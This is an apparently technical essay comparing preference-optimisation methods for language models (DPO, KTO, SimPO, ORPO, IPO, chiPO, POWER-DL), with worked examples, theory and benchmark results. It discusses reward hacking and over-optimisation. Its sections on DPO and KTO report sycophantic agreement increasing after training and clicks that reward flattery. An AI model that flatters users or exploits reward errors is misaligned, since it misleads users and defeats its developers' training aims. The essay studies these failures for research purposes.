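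Someone in the larger group picks A with probability σ(2), or 88%, and someone in the smaller group does so with probability σ(−5), or 0.7%. A therefore wins 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 0.7% = 53% of all comparisons, but B is better on average by 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The smaller group's strong feelings hardly register, because each comparison is one vote. Its members already pick B more than 99% of the time, and if they cared ten times as much, the labels would barely change. With noisier choices, strength of preference does show:

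| s | Share of comparisons A wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 53% |
| Very large | 60% |

At s = 1, members of the larger group often pick B by accident because they care less, so B comes out ahead. Perfectly careful labellers would therefore make the result worse here. The developer can't fix the problem with better analysis of the labels either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons and ignores who made them can always recover the average utilities, even with unlimited data. Theorems on "distortion" quantify how much average utility such methods can lose.

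Average utility is not the only reasonable goal. The Borda count, by counting each person's vote once, keeps a few people with extreme preferences from deciding everything, an outcome Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous. A developer might well prefer the Borda count after thinking about it, but in standard practice it comes with the loss function, so nobody has to choose it deliberately.

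Optimisation then enlarges A's narrow win. A 53% share corresponds to a reward gap of 0.125 in A's favour. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy produces A 78% of the time at β = 0.1 and 92% of the time at β = 0.05. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, DPO reaches the same percentages because it fits the same Bradley-Terry model to the same labels.

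## The case for training directly on preference pairs

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, so any advantage of DPO must come from how training reaches it. DPO's supporters argue that its training is safer, because the policy has no separate reward model to exploit, and that it requires much less compute.

### What drops out of the training loop

In RLHF, exploits grow through repetition. When the policy happens to write a response with a feature that the reward model overrates, training makes such responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. The word "galactic" probably spread through Baldo and colleagues' short stories this way. Standard DPO has no such loop because it trains only on responses that labellers have compared. It therefore never uses a reward model's wrong scores for unfamiliar responses, which Gao and colleagues blamed for most of the fall in quality.

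The argument is weaker for spurious features. If labellers tended to choose long answers, DPO learns that tendency from the pairs just as a reward model would. Unwanted behaviour can also increase during DPO. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

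DPO's memory savings are easier to establish. RLHF with PPO usually keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value network that predicts how much reward a response will earn. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, and storing the reference's log-probabilities in advance halves peak memory, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

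Removing the value network also makes training more stable. Whether training should make a response more probable depends on how its reward compares with the typical reward for that prompt. A response with a reward of 5 should become less probable if the typical reward is 7, and more probable if it is 3. PPO uses the value network to estimate this baseline. Rafailov and colleagues argue that without a baseline the updates can vary so much that learning becomes unstable, but that a value network can itself be hard to train. DPO always compares two responses to the same prompt, so the baseline cancels.

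All this mattered most to groups without a large laboratory's resources. When DPO appeared in May 2023, many of them were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most openly available "aligned" models had received only supervised fine-tuning, as Lambert recalls in his lecture. The DPO loss takes about four lines of code, but people needed until the autumn to find the right data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates. Models such as Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 followed, and later Llama 3 Instruct.

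DPO therefore still needs some tuning, though less than PPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained Llama-3.1 on safety data with several values of β, and the quality of DPO's responses collapsed when β was 0.01.

### Reward hacking was a later reason

In the introduction to the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues complain that RLHF is complex, requires training several language models, and spends a lot of computation on sampling from the policy during training. They don't mention reward hacking there. Their abstract adds that RLHF is often unstable and that DPO avoids significant tuning. At the end of the paper, they raise over-optimisation as an open question about DPO. The win rate in one of their experiments had slipped a little late in training, and they wondered whether this was over-optimisation.

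A year later, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) gave a different reason for DPO in *Insights into Alignment*. They write that RLHF "faces limitations such as reward hacking", and begin the next sentence, which introduces DPO, with "Therefore". The source they cite for reward hacking is from 2024, after DPO came out. Cherednichenko and Klypa also list reward hacking, along with computing time and memory, among the limitations that led to direct methods.

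Other accounts stay closer to the original. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) cites the overhead of RLHF's two stages as the reason for DPO, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites practical efficiency. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) falls in between, saying that reliable reward models are hard to train and that a bad one can spoil the policy.

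So the reward-hacking rationale came later. It could still be right, but DPO's inventors didn't design their experiments to test it.

### DPO's first results

Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2-large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence they measured. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the true reward, which had no errors to exploit. At least part of DPO's lead must therefore have come from PPO optimising poorly, rather than from DPO being harder to exploit.

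The DPO paper compared DPO with PPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. DPO's quality also held up better when responses were sampled more randomly. In direct comparisons between the two methods, people chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On the same comparisons, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which one better covered the important points, and 54% when also asked to consider concision. The main results use the second prompt because it generally came closer to the human verdicts.

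The dialogue experiment had no proper PPO baseline because the team couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than an untuned base model. They used best-of-n sampling with n = 128 as a stand-in. DPO did about as well as this compute-intensive procedure, and was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the responses that labellers had chosen.

In 2023, these results made a good case for trying DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Developers of open models still use it, often as one stage among several. The recipes for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 put DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model trained with one pass of offline DPO before reinforcement learning.

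DPO has many variants, most of which change the loss to fix a particular fault. IPO, for example, limits how far training can push the two responses apart. KTO, SimPO and ORPO each simplify DPO by removing something it requires.

### KTO: good and bad labels without pairs

DPO needs comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, which are scarce and expensive. Ratings of single responses, such as a thumbs-up, are much easier to collect. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for such ratings in *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It is named after the psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

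Write ℓ for log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which is the implicit reward before multiplying by β. With default settings the loss is

good response: 1 − σ(β(ℓ − z))

bad response: 1 − σ(β(z − ℓ))

The reference point z is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so a good response has a low loss only if its probability has risen by more than the policy's general drift. To save time, the team estimates z by matching each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt, which they admit biases the estimate.

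Developers using KTO can weight good and bad labels differently. When there are ten bad responses for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving each good one 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. KTO takes the shape of its loss from prospect theory more than the numbers. In prospect theory, losses typically count about 2.25 times as much as gains, whereas KTO weights the two equally by default, and the team found that weighting gains slightly more usually worked best.

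The shape of the loss matters because of labelling errors. Let u stand for β(ℓ − z) on a good response in KTO, and for the margin between the two implicit rewards in DPO. A very negative u means the policy strongly contradicts the label. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes u upwards.

| u | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
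| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO gives the most weight to the labels that the policy contradicts most, some of which are mistakes. KTO gives these labels almost no weight, but it also gives little weight to correct labels that are hard to learn, so Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better when the data contain little noise or inconsistency.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that when labels contradict each other, DPO can leave the policy favouring the response that most labellers rejected. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, but the reference policy writes B three times as often as A. DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). At β = 0.5 that is a factor of 2.25, less than the 3 needed to offset the reference policy, so the trained policy still writes B 57% of the time. They prove that a KTO update in such a case increases the probability of A relative to B.

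This comparison is a little unfair to DPO because it compares DPO's endpoint with KTO's direction. DPO also moves towards A from the reference, but it stops when its modelled preference reaches 60%. KTO has no such stopping point. A counts as good in 60% of the labels and bad in 40%, so the net push is always towards A, though it fades. A developer wants this if the 40% were careless, but if they have a lasting preference for B, KTO overrides it more completely than DPO does. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours the majority and that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

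In one experiment, KTO used one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a public dataset, so it had 72% less data than DPO. KTO's win rate was 63% and DPO's was 60%. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the safer conclusion is that KTO did about as well with far less data.

KTO makes it easy to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks without a reward model. But it would still learn from clicks that reward flattery, which are the suspected problem with the GPT-4o update.

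### SimPO: scoring without a reference policy

DPO's implicit reward compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's, but only the policy's own probabilities determine what it generates, so the two can rank a pair of responses differently. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training moves these to −57 and −53. The implicit reward is now higher for the chosen response, but the policy is still e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to generate the rejected one.

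Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that this is common. Among the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by implicit reward, almost half had a chosen response with a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. Their loss uses that average as the score:

loss = −log σ( c · log π(chosen|x) / |chosen| − c · log π(rejected|x) / |rejected| − γ )

Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the response lengths in tokens. Meng and colleagues write β for c, but c only scales the scores and doesn't pull the policy towards a reference. The target margin γ is how far the chosen response's score must exceed the rejected one's before the loss treats the pair as well separated.

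Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Without the division, training has to inflate the probability of long text whenever the chosen response is longer. The team tested each part on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own and the score is adjusted for length. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SimPO won 21.5% of the time. Setting the margin γ to zero lowered this to 16.8%. Removing length normalisation lowered it to 11.9% and made the output long and repetitive. Too large a margin also made responses worse.

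Dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20% and memory per processor by about 10%, compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO. The memory saving is much smaller than Lambert's figure of half, probably because training also requires memory for gradients and other working data, which a frozen copy doesn't use. Meng and colleagues note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately.

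SimPO also shows that the compute and safety arguments for training directly on preference pairs can conflict. Dropping the reference model removes the explicit restraint on how far the policy moves, and Meng and colleagues warn that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, with a low loss and degenerate output. They saw no such collapse when they tuned it properly. The KL divergence stayed fairly small, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the models.

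### ORPO: one stage instead of two

DPO normally starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF and found that the rejected responses became more probable too. Both kinds are replies in the same sort of conversation, and ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise the worse one.

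ORPO adds the penalty to fine-tuning itself. Let P be the typical probability per token of a response, that is, e raised to its average log-probability. The odds are P / (1 − P), and the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ] )

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response, and the second favours the chosen response over the rejected one. Hong and colleagues kept the second term's coefficient λ small, using 0.1 for Mistral and 0.2 for Llama-2. If P is 0.30 for the chosen response and 0.25 for the rejected one, the first term is 1.20 and the second, weighted by λ = 0.1, is 0.06. Hong and colleagues use odds because, in their analysis, a plain ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected responses too severely while the model is still learning the basic task.

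ORPO removes the reference policy and the separate fine-tuning stage, and each pair requires two passes through a model instead of four. In the ORPO paper's tests on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, ORPO's responses beat PPO's 66% to 86% of the time. The judge was a reward model trained on the same preference data, which is awkward because part of ORPO's appeal is that it doesn't need a reward model.

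### What this view predicts

If over-optimisation comes mostly from wrong scores for unfamiliar responses, a policy trained on fixed pairs should over-optimise less than one trained by RLHF. Its true quality should be higher at the same KL divergence from the reference, and should peak later or fall more slowly as the divergence grows. The comparison has to be made at equal divergence, because otherwise a method that barely changes the policy would appear to resist over-optimisation. The prediction applies better to DPO than to SimPO or ORPO, whose losses contain no reference policy to limit divergence.

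The view makes no comparable promise to people who disagree, since DPO keeps RLHF's single reward and fits it to the same pooled labels.

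## The case for more cautious training on the same pairs

DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset, but it also changes the probability of other responses, because probabilities must sum to 1. Its loss depends only on the margin between the two responses in a pair, so the loss can fall even while both become less probable. The lost probability then goes to responses that no labeller has compared. DPO can therefore make bad, unfamiliar responses more likely even without errors in a separate reward model.

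Some researchers conclude that the preference pairs are good enough but that the loss gives them too much weight. They keep the dataset fixed and modify the loss so that weak evidence changes the policy less.

### IPO: a limit on every pair

Suppose that three people compare responses A and B, and all three choose A. This is weak evidence of unanimity, since it would happen about half the time if only 80% of people preferred A. DPO nevertheless fits the labels as a preference of 100%, which requires an infinite margin. The margin is β times the log-ratio gap:

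gap = log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)]

An infinite margin requires an infinite gap at any positive β. A larger β makes the push to widen the gap fade sooner, but the push never reaches zero.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) traces this diagnosis to Azar and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that dropping the separate reward model removes an important restraint, so DPO may produce a policy that always gives the same answer. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives finite scores even to unanimous pairs, and the KL penalty can counterbalance finite scores.

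Instead of a reward score, identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the chance that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. In the version that *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, the comparison policy is the reference policy. The chance of winning can't exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL term, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, so it allows cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

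A rearrangement like DPO's turns this objective into a squared loss on each pair, with the chosen response as A and the rejected one as B:

loss = (gap − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, the target gap is 5. Training raises the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and then stops, because a larger gap would increase the loss.

The target gap is based on each response's win rate. If the comparison policy writes A and B equally often and A always beats B, then A wins 75% of its contests and B wins 25%. This counts a contest between a response and itself as half a win. The difference is 0.5, and dividing it by β gives a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. When labels conflict, some set the target at 5 and others at −5, and the learned gap falls between them.

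| Share of labels for A | Gap under DPO, β = 0.1 | Gap under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an artificial experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. The experiment used a bandit problem, a choice among fixed options, which is much simpler than training a language model.

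*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because of this limit, IPO can reach zero loss on a pair while the policy still favours the rejected response. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 10 nats and IPO's target is a shift of 5 nats towards the preferred one, the policy will still favour the rejected response by 5 nats when it meets the target. A smaller β would fix this pair but loosen the limit on all the others. IPO also sets the same target for a pair judged by one person as for a pair on which a thousand people agree.

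### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar responses

Pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning, distinguishes between those two pairs. When the data contain little evidence about a response, the method assumes the response is bad. This targets the inaccurate scores for unfamiliar responses, which Gao and colleagues blamed for most over-optimisation. It does little to correct a consistent fault in the labels, such as a preference for flattery, because the data cover flattery well.

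Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, judge each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels reasonably well:

maximise over π the minimum over r of: η · [average r of π's responses − average r of baseline responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + loss of r on the pairs

The number η sets the degree of pessimism. Subtracting a baseline is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. In the inner minimisation, giving a low score to a response that wins many comparisons raises the loss on the pairs, but giving one to a response that appears in no pair does not. A policy that relies on responses outside the pairs therefore scores poorly.

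Nobody can run this search directly on a large language model. Liu and colleagues swap the order of the maximum and the minimum and apply DPO's rearrangement, which leaves

loss = DPO loss − ηβ · log π(chosen|x)

The added term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Other baselines are possible, but the team used the chosen responses in their experiments.

An example with three responses, a, b and c, illustrates the effect. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy writes a and b 45% of the time each and c 10% of the time. The dataset is a single pair in which a beat b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability, no matter how the rest is split between a and c. A policy that writes a half the time and c the other half therefore minimizes the loss, even though c is the worst response and isn't in the dataset. Adding −log π(a) to the loss leaves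 only one solution, which is to always write a.

β can't do the same job. Liu and colleagues show that in DPO's update for a single pair, β changes the size of the push but not its direction, while the fine-tuning term changes the direction. In their experiments on two Zephyr chat models, the term greatly reduced the fall in the probability of chosen responses that DPO causes, and it improved scores on two standard benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

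Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derive nearly the same loss in a different way in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. They fit a reward function to the labels but penalise it according to the highest value any policy could achieve under it, after the KL penalty. If two reward functions fit equally well, this favours the one with the lower achievable value. After the DPO rearrangement, the penalty becomes a term that raises the probability of responses from a fixed "calibration" policy. Reversing the term's sign gives a method for online training, where optimism is useful because it leads the policy to try unfamiliar responses, which can then be labelled.

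Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) bring back separate reward models in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Here, the policy is trained so that its implicit rewards match the reward models' scores. Because those scores are finite, a unanimous label no longer requires an infinite margin. The method is pessimistic because it uses several reward models and trains the policy against the least favourable one. Models fitted to the same pairs should differ most on responses that the pairs barely cover.

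### χPO: measuring coverage and penalising the lack of it

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that DPO's restraint, the KL divergence, measures the wrong thing. They give each policy a coverage coefficient, which is the average coverage ratio with the reference policy as the data source:

C(π) = average, over responses y that π writes, of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

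The reference itself has a coefficient of 1, and a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response has a coefficient of a million.

The coefficient limits how wrong a fitted reward can be on the policy's responses. If the typical error in reward differences is ε on the reference's responses, the average error on the policy's responses is at most ε√C(π). With ε = 0.1 and a coefficient of 25, the error could reach 0.5. For the policy that always gives the one-in-a-million response, the error could reach a thousand times ε. The KL divergence of that policy is only 13.8 nats, because KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio.

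Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2 and so rises with the coefficient C(π). Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing a response's score of β log z with β(z + log z), where z is the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

| Probability ratio z | log z (DPO) | z + log z (χPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
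| 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 104.6 |

The two links treat a response that has become less probable almost identically. When a response becomes more probable, χPO's score rises much faster, so the policy can fit the same label with a smaller change. Suppose β is 0.1, the labels imply a reward gap of 1, and the rejected response keeps its original probability. DPO then has to multiply the chosen response's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, compared with about 8.8 for χPO.

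χPO keeps the logarithm in the link because, with the χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and then the step that recovers rewards from probabilities fails. χPO also clips the difference between the two scores so that extreme ratios can't dominate.

### What χPO guarantees

Global coverage would require a small coefficient for every possible policy. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs one only for the policy that the developer hopes to match, a condition known as single-policy coverage. For any comparison policy π*, with a suitable β, the average true reward of χPO's policy falls short of π*'s by at most

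constant × √(C(π*) / n)

where n is the number of pairs. Matching a policy with a coefficient of 200 takes about 100 times as many pairs as matching one with a coefficient of 2, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many. Badly covered policies elsewhere do no harm. For DPO, earlier theory gives a requirement that grows with the worst coefficient of any policy the model could represent.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, that differences in implicit reward are bounded, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the single-policy guarantee for preferences that don't come from any score. The constant also grows as e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward, so it is about 7 for a range of 1 and 22,000 for a range of 5. They regard this growth as unavoidable under the Bradley-Terry model. The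 theorem is therefore more useful for comparing how methods scale than for estimating how many pairs a project needs.

An example from the paper illustrates the guarantee. One prompt has four possible responses. One is common and decent, worth 0.5. Two others are rare, one excellent and the other worthless. With ten pairs sampled from the reference policy, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears. The labels then can't show which rare response is excellent, and the fitted reward may rank the worthless one higher. The last two columns show the resulting policies at β = 0.1.

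| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare, worthless | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Common, worthless | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 2% |

Although DPO and χPO use the same mistaken scores, the average true reward is 0.03 under DPO and 0.36 under χPO, compared with 0.30 under the reference. DPO also makes every response in its dataset less probable. A larger β would protect DPO from the error, but it would then learn too little from the good comparisons, and no value of β raises its average true reward above 0.34 here.

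### χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, starting from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries with those in the dataset for 512 prompts. The table gives win rates averaged over three training runs of each version.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
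| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual settings for DPO, a β of 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the variation between runs. χPO's advantage appears when training goes on too long or β is too small. This helps developers who don't have the resources to search for good settings, but the best χPO model is hardly better than the best DPO model. Part of χPO's advantage comes from staying much closer to the reference model at the same β, and the table doesn't compare the methods at equal KL divergence.

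The experiments also depart from the theory, because the full link sometimes made training unstable. Huang and colleagues instead used a more general link and searched over two extra settings that DPO doesn't have. Judging by the settings they list, five of the six χPO results come from a link that replaces z with its fourth root. At a ratio of 100, this softer link gives at most 7.8, while the full link gives 104.6. They say their proof method would also cover the softer link, with a somewhat slower rate. The results are therefore evidence for a stronger penalty than KL, but most of them don't test the exact formula in the theorem.

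### Two ways that a rare label can mislead

Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy wrote the training responses. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study what can happen when other models wrote them, as in many public datasets. The two researchers, both at Meta, distinguish two kinds of what they call reward hacking, and both start from chance errors in the labels:

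- In Type I, a poor response that the data barely cover looks good by chance, and training makes it more probable.
- In Type II, a good response that the data barely cover looks bad by chance, and training makes the starting policy worse by suppressing it.

Their example of Type I has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Out of N pairs, all but about one compare A with B. The chance that exactly one pair compares A with C is at least 37%, and C wins such a comparison 27% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. So in about one dataset in ten, the only evidence about C is a single win over the best response. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because in this example C's share of the pairs shrinks as N grows.

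Each response has an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that number. To make the task easier, Rashidinejad and Tian supply the correct numbers for A and B. Only C's number remains to be learned, and the only pair that affects it favours C. DPO therefore raises C's number to 1 for any β.

| Response | True reward | Starting policy | Best allowed policy | After DPO |
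|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| B | 0 | 33% | 21% | 16% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 21% | 42% |

The average true reward is 0.42 instead of 0.58. IPO and SimPO produce the same policy. IPO's target caps the gap, but here the target is beyond the policy's reach, so the cap has no effect.

In the Type II example, C is the only good response, and the starting policy, already the best one allowed, produces it 58% of the time. C then loses its only comparison with A. DPO, SimPO, χPO with β up to 1, and DPO plus fine-tuning all reduce C's probability to 33%. The damage in these examples is modest because the numbers are bounded. The examples show that such failures are possible, but not how often real datasets produce them.

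### POWER-DL: weighted entropy and changing labels

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a separate remedy for each type. POWER, which addresses Type I, judges policies by the least favourable plausible reward, as Liu and colleagues do, but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy:

H_w(π) = − sum over y of w(y) · π(y|x) · log π(y|x)

With all weights equal to 1 this is ordinary entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses. The bonus contains no reference policy. Rashidinejad and Tian see that as an advantage, because a KL penalty can stop a policy from learning a response that the data cover well but the starting model rarely writes. They set w(y) to 1 divided by the response's length. With equal weights, the bound on POWER's shortfall grows in proportion to response length, and with these weights it grows only with the logarithm. The loss becomes

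loss = −log σ( c · [ (log π(chosen|x) + 1) / |chosen| − (log π(rejected|x) + 1) / |rejected| ] ) − η · c · log π(chosen|x) / |chosen|

The constant c, which Rashidinejad and Tian write as β, here sets the strength of the entropy bonus. The loss resembles SimPO's, but it adds a fine-tuning term and its margin depends on the lengths of the two responses. The fine-tuning term prevents the failure in the Type I example because nearly all the chosen responses are A or B, and making C more probable would take probability away from them. POWER finds the best allowed policy with enough pairs and a large enough η, but it still fails on the Type II example.

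Dynamic labels, the "DL" in POWER-DL, address Type II. Each label starts at full strength and moves during training towards the value at which it would no longer change the policy. Labels move at the same rate for every pair, but the policy responds faster to pairs that appear more often. The policy therefore learns the preference in a frequent comparison before the label has moved much, but stays near where it started on a rare one because the label weakens first. The developer sets the rate, which determines how rare a comparison must be for this to happen.

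Rashidinejad and Tian prove this for a few responses with repeated comparisons. Preference datasets for language models seldom repeat a pair, so "rare" there has to mean something like "unlike the other examples", and their proof doesn't cover that case. They leave analyzing it, and analyzing the two remedies together, to future work.

The tests used Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters. Two of the four setups used existing pairs, about 7,000 from HelpSteer2 in one and 61,000 from the UltraFeedback dataset in the other. In the other two setups, the starting model wrote new responses to the same prompts and a reward model picked the best and worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

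| Prompts and source of responses | DPO | DPO plus fine-tuning | χPO | SimPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing pairs | 18.5% | 18.3% | 11.1% | 25.4% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, starting model | 40.9% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, existing pairs | 22.5% | 19.1% | 13.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, starting model | 44.2% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 43.2% | 49.0% |

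The paper's headline result is a gain over DPO of up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark that compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Both figures come from the first row's setup. In the other three setups, the gains range from 4.5 to 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 3.1 to 5.2 on Arena-Hard. POWER-DL has the highest score in every row of the table, though χPO beat it by a point on Arena-Hard in the second setup. IPO slightly beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with HelpSteer2 prompts but scored well below it with UltraFeedback.

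It is less clear that resistance to misleading labels explains the gains. SimPO, which divides by length as POWER-DL does but has no pessimism, achieves about half of POWER-DL's gain in the first row. POWER without dynamic labels reached 29.6% in that row, so dynamic labels account for about two points. The better evidence for the paper's explanation is that POWER-DL kept or improved the starting models' scores on tests of mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions, while SimPO sometimes made mathematics scores much worse.

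### The dispute over the guarantees

Huang and colleagues object to the step in the derivation of DPO plus fine-tuning where Liu and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum. The swap is valid if the set of possible reward functions is convex (any average of two members is also a member) or close enough to it. Liu and colleagues state a condition of this kind, and simple linear reward functions meet it, but Huang and colleagues say that large language models don't.

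Their counterexample extends the one with two rare responses. When neither appears in the data, the two candidate reward functions fit the labels equally well. The corresponding policies also give the same probabilities to every response that does appear, so the fine-tuning term can't distinguish them, and training may settle on the wrong one. With a small β, the shortfall then stays above a fixed amount however many pairs there are. With a larger β, the lower limit on the shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n, where n is the number of pairs. Going from a thousand pairs to a million halves 1/log n but divides χPO's 1/√n by about 32.

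The original pessimistic objective keeps its guarantee without convexity, so this result is a problem only for the shortcut that makes the objective practical. POWER uses the same shortcut under the same kind of condition, so its guarantee has the same gap for real language models.

Rashidinejad and Tian reply with an example in which χPO fails. Responses A and B are good, C is bad, and the starting policy, which produces C 16% of the time, is already the best one allowed. C wins its only comparison. For β up to 1/3, χPO raises C's probability to 33%, and the average true reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67. This happens even though the new policy stays close to the starting one, with a KL divergence of only about 0.1 nats.

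χPO fails here because it uses the reference policy's probabilities to judge what the data cover. That works if the reference wrote the pairs. In the example it did not, so a response that makes up 16% of the reference's output appears in a single pair. Doubling its probability looks safe to χPO when the evidence for it is almost nil. Rashidinejad and Tian acknowledge that this case lies outside the assumptions of Huang and colleagues' theorem, but call those assumptions restrictive because developers so often reuse other models' data.

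The benchmark results fit this explanation. χPO did much worse than DPO on existing pairs and slightly better on pairs from the starting model. The comparison may be unfair to χPO, since Rashidinejad and Tian define it with the full link that Huang and colleagues had found unstable. Still, a developer with a public dataset has little reason to rely on χPO's guarantee. Fine-tuning the reference on the chosen responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for DPO, would bring the data closer to what the theorem assumes. Sampling new pairs from the starting model would satisfy that assumption, but the new pairs would need labels, which in these experiments came from a reward model.

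## The case against one score for people who disagree

Most of the cautious methods assume that each response has one true reward and try to estimate it more safely. If people want different things, no such reward exists. Researchers who take this view object to DPO as much as to RLHF, because DPO's implicit reward is also a single score for everyone. Some replace scores with direct comparisons between responses, while others fit separate scores for different groups of people or different criteria.

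### Three responses and two possible winners

Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, B, A. Everyone's choices follow their ranking.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

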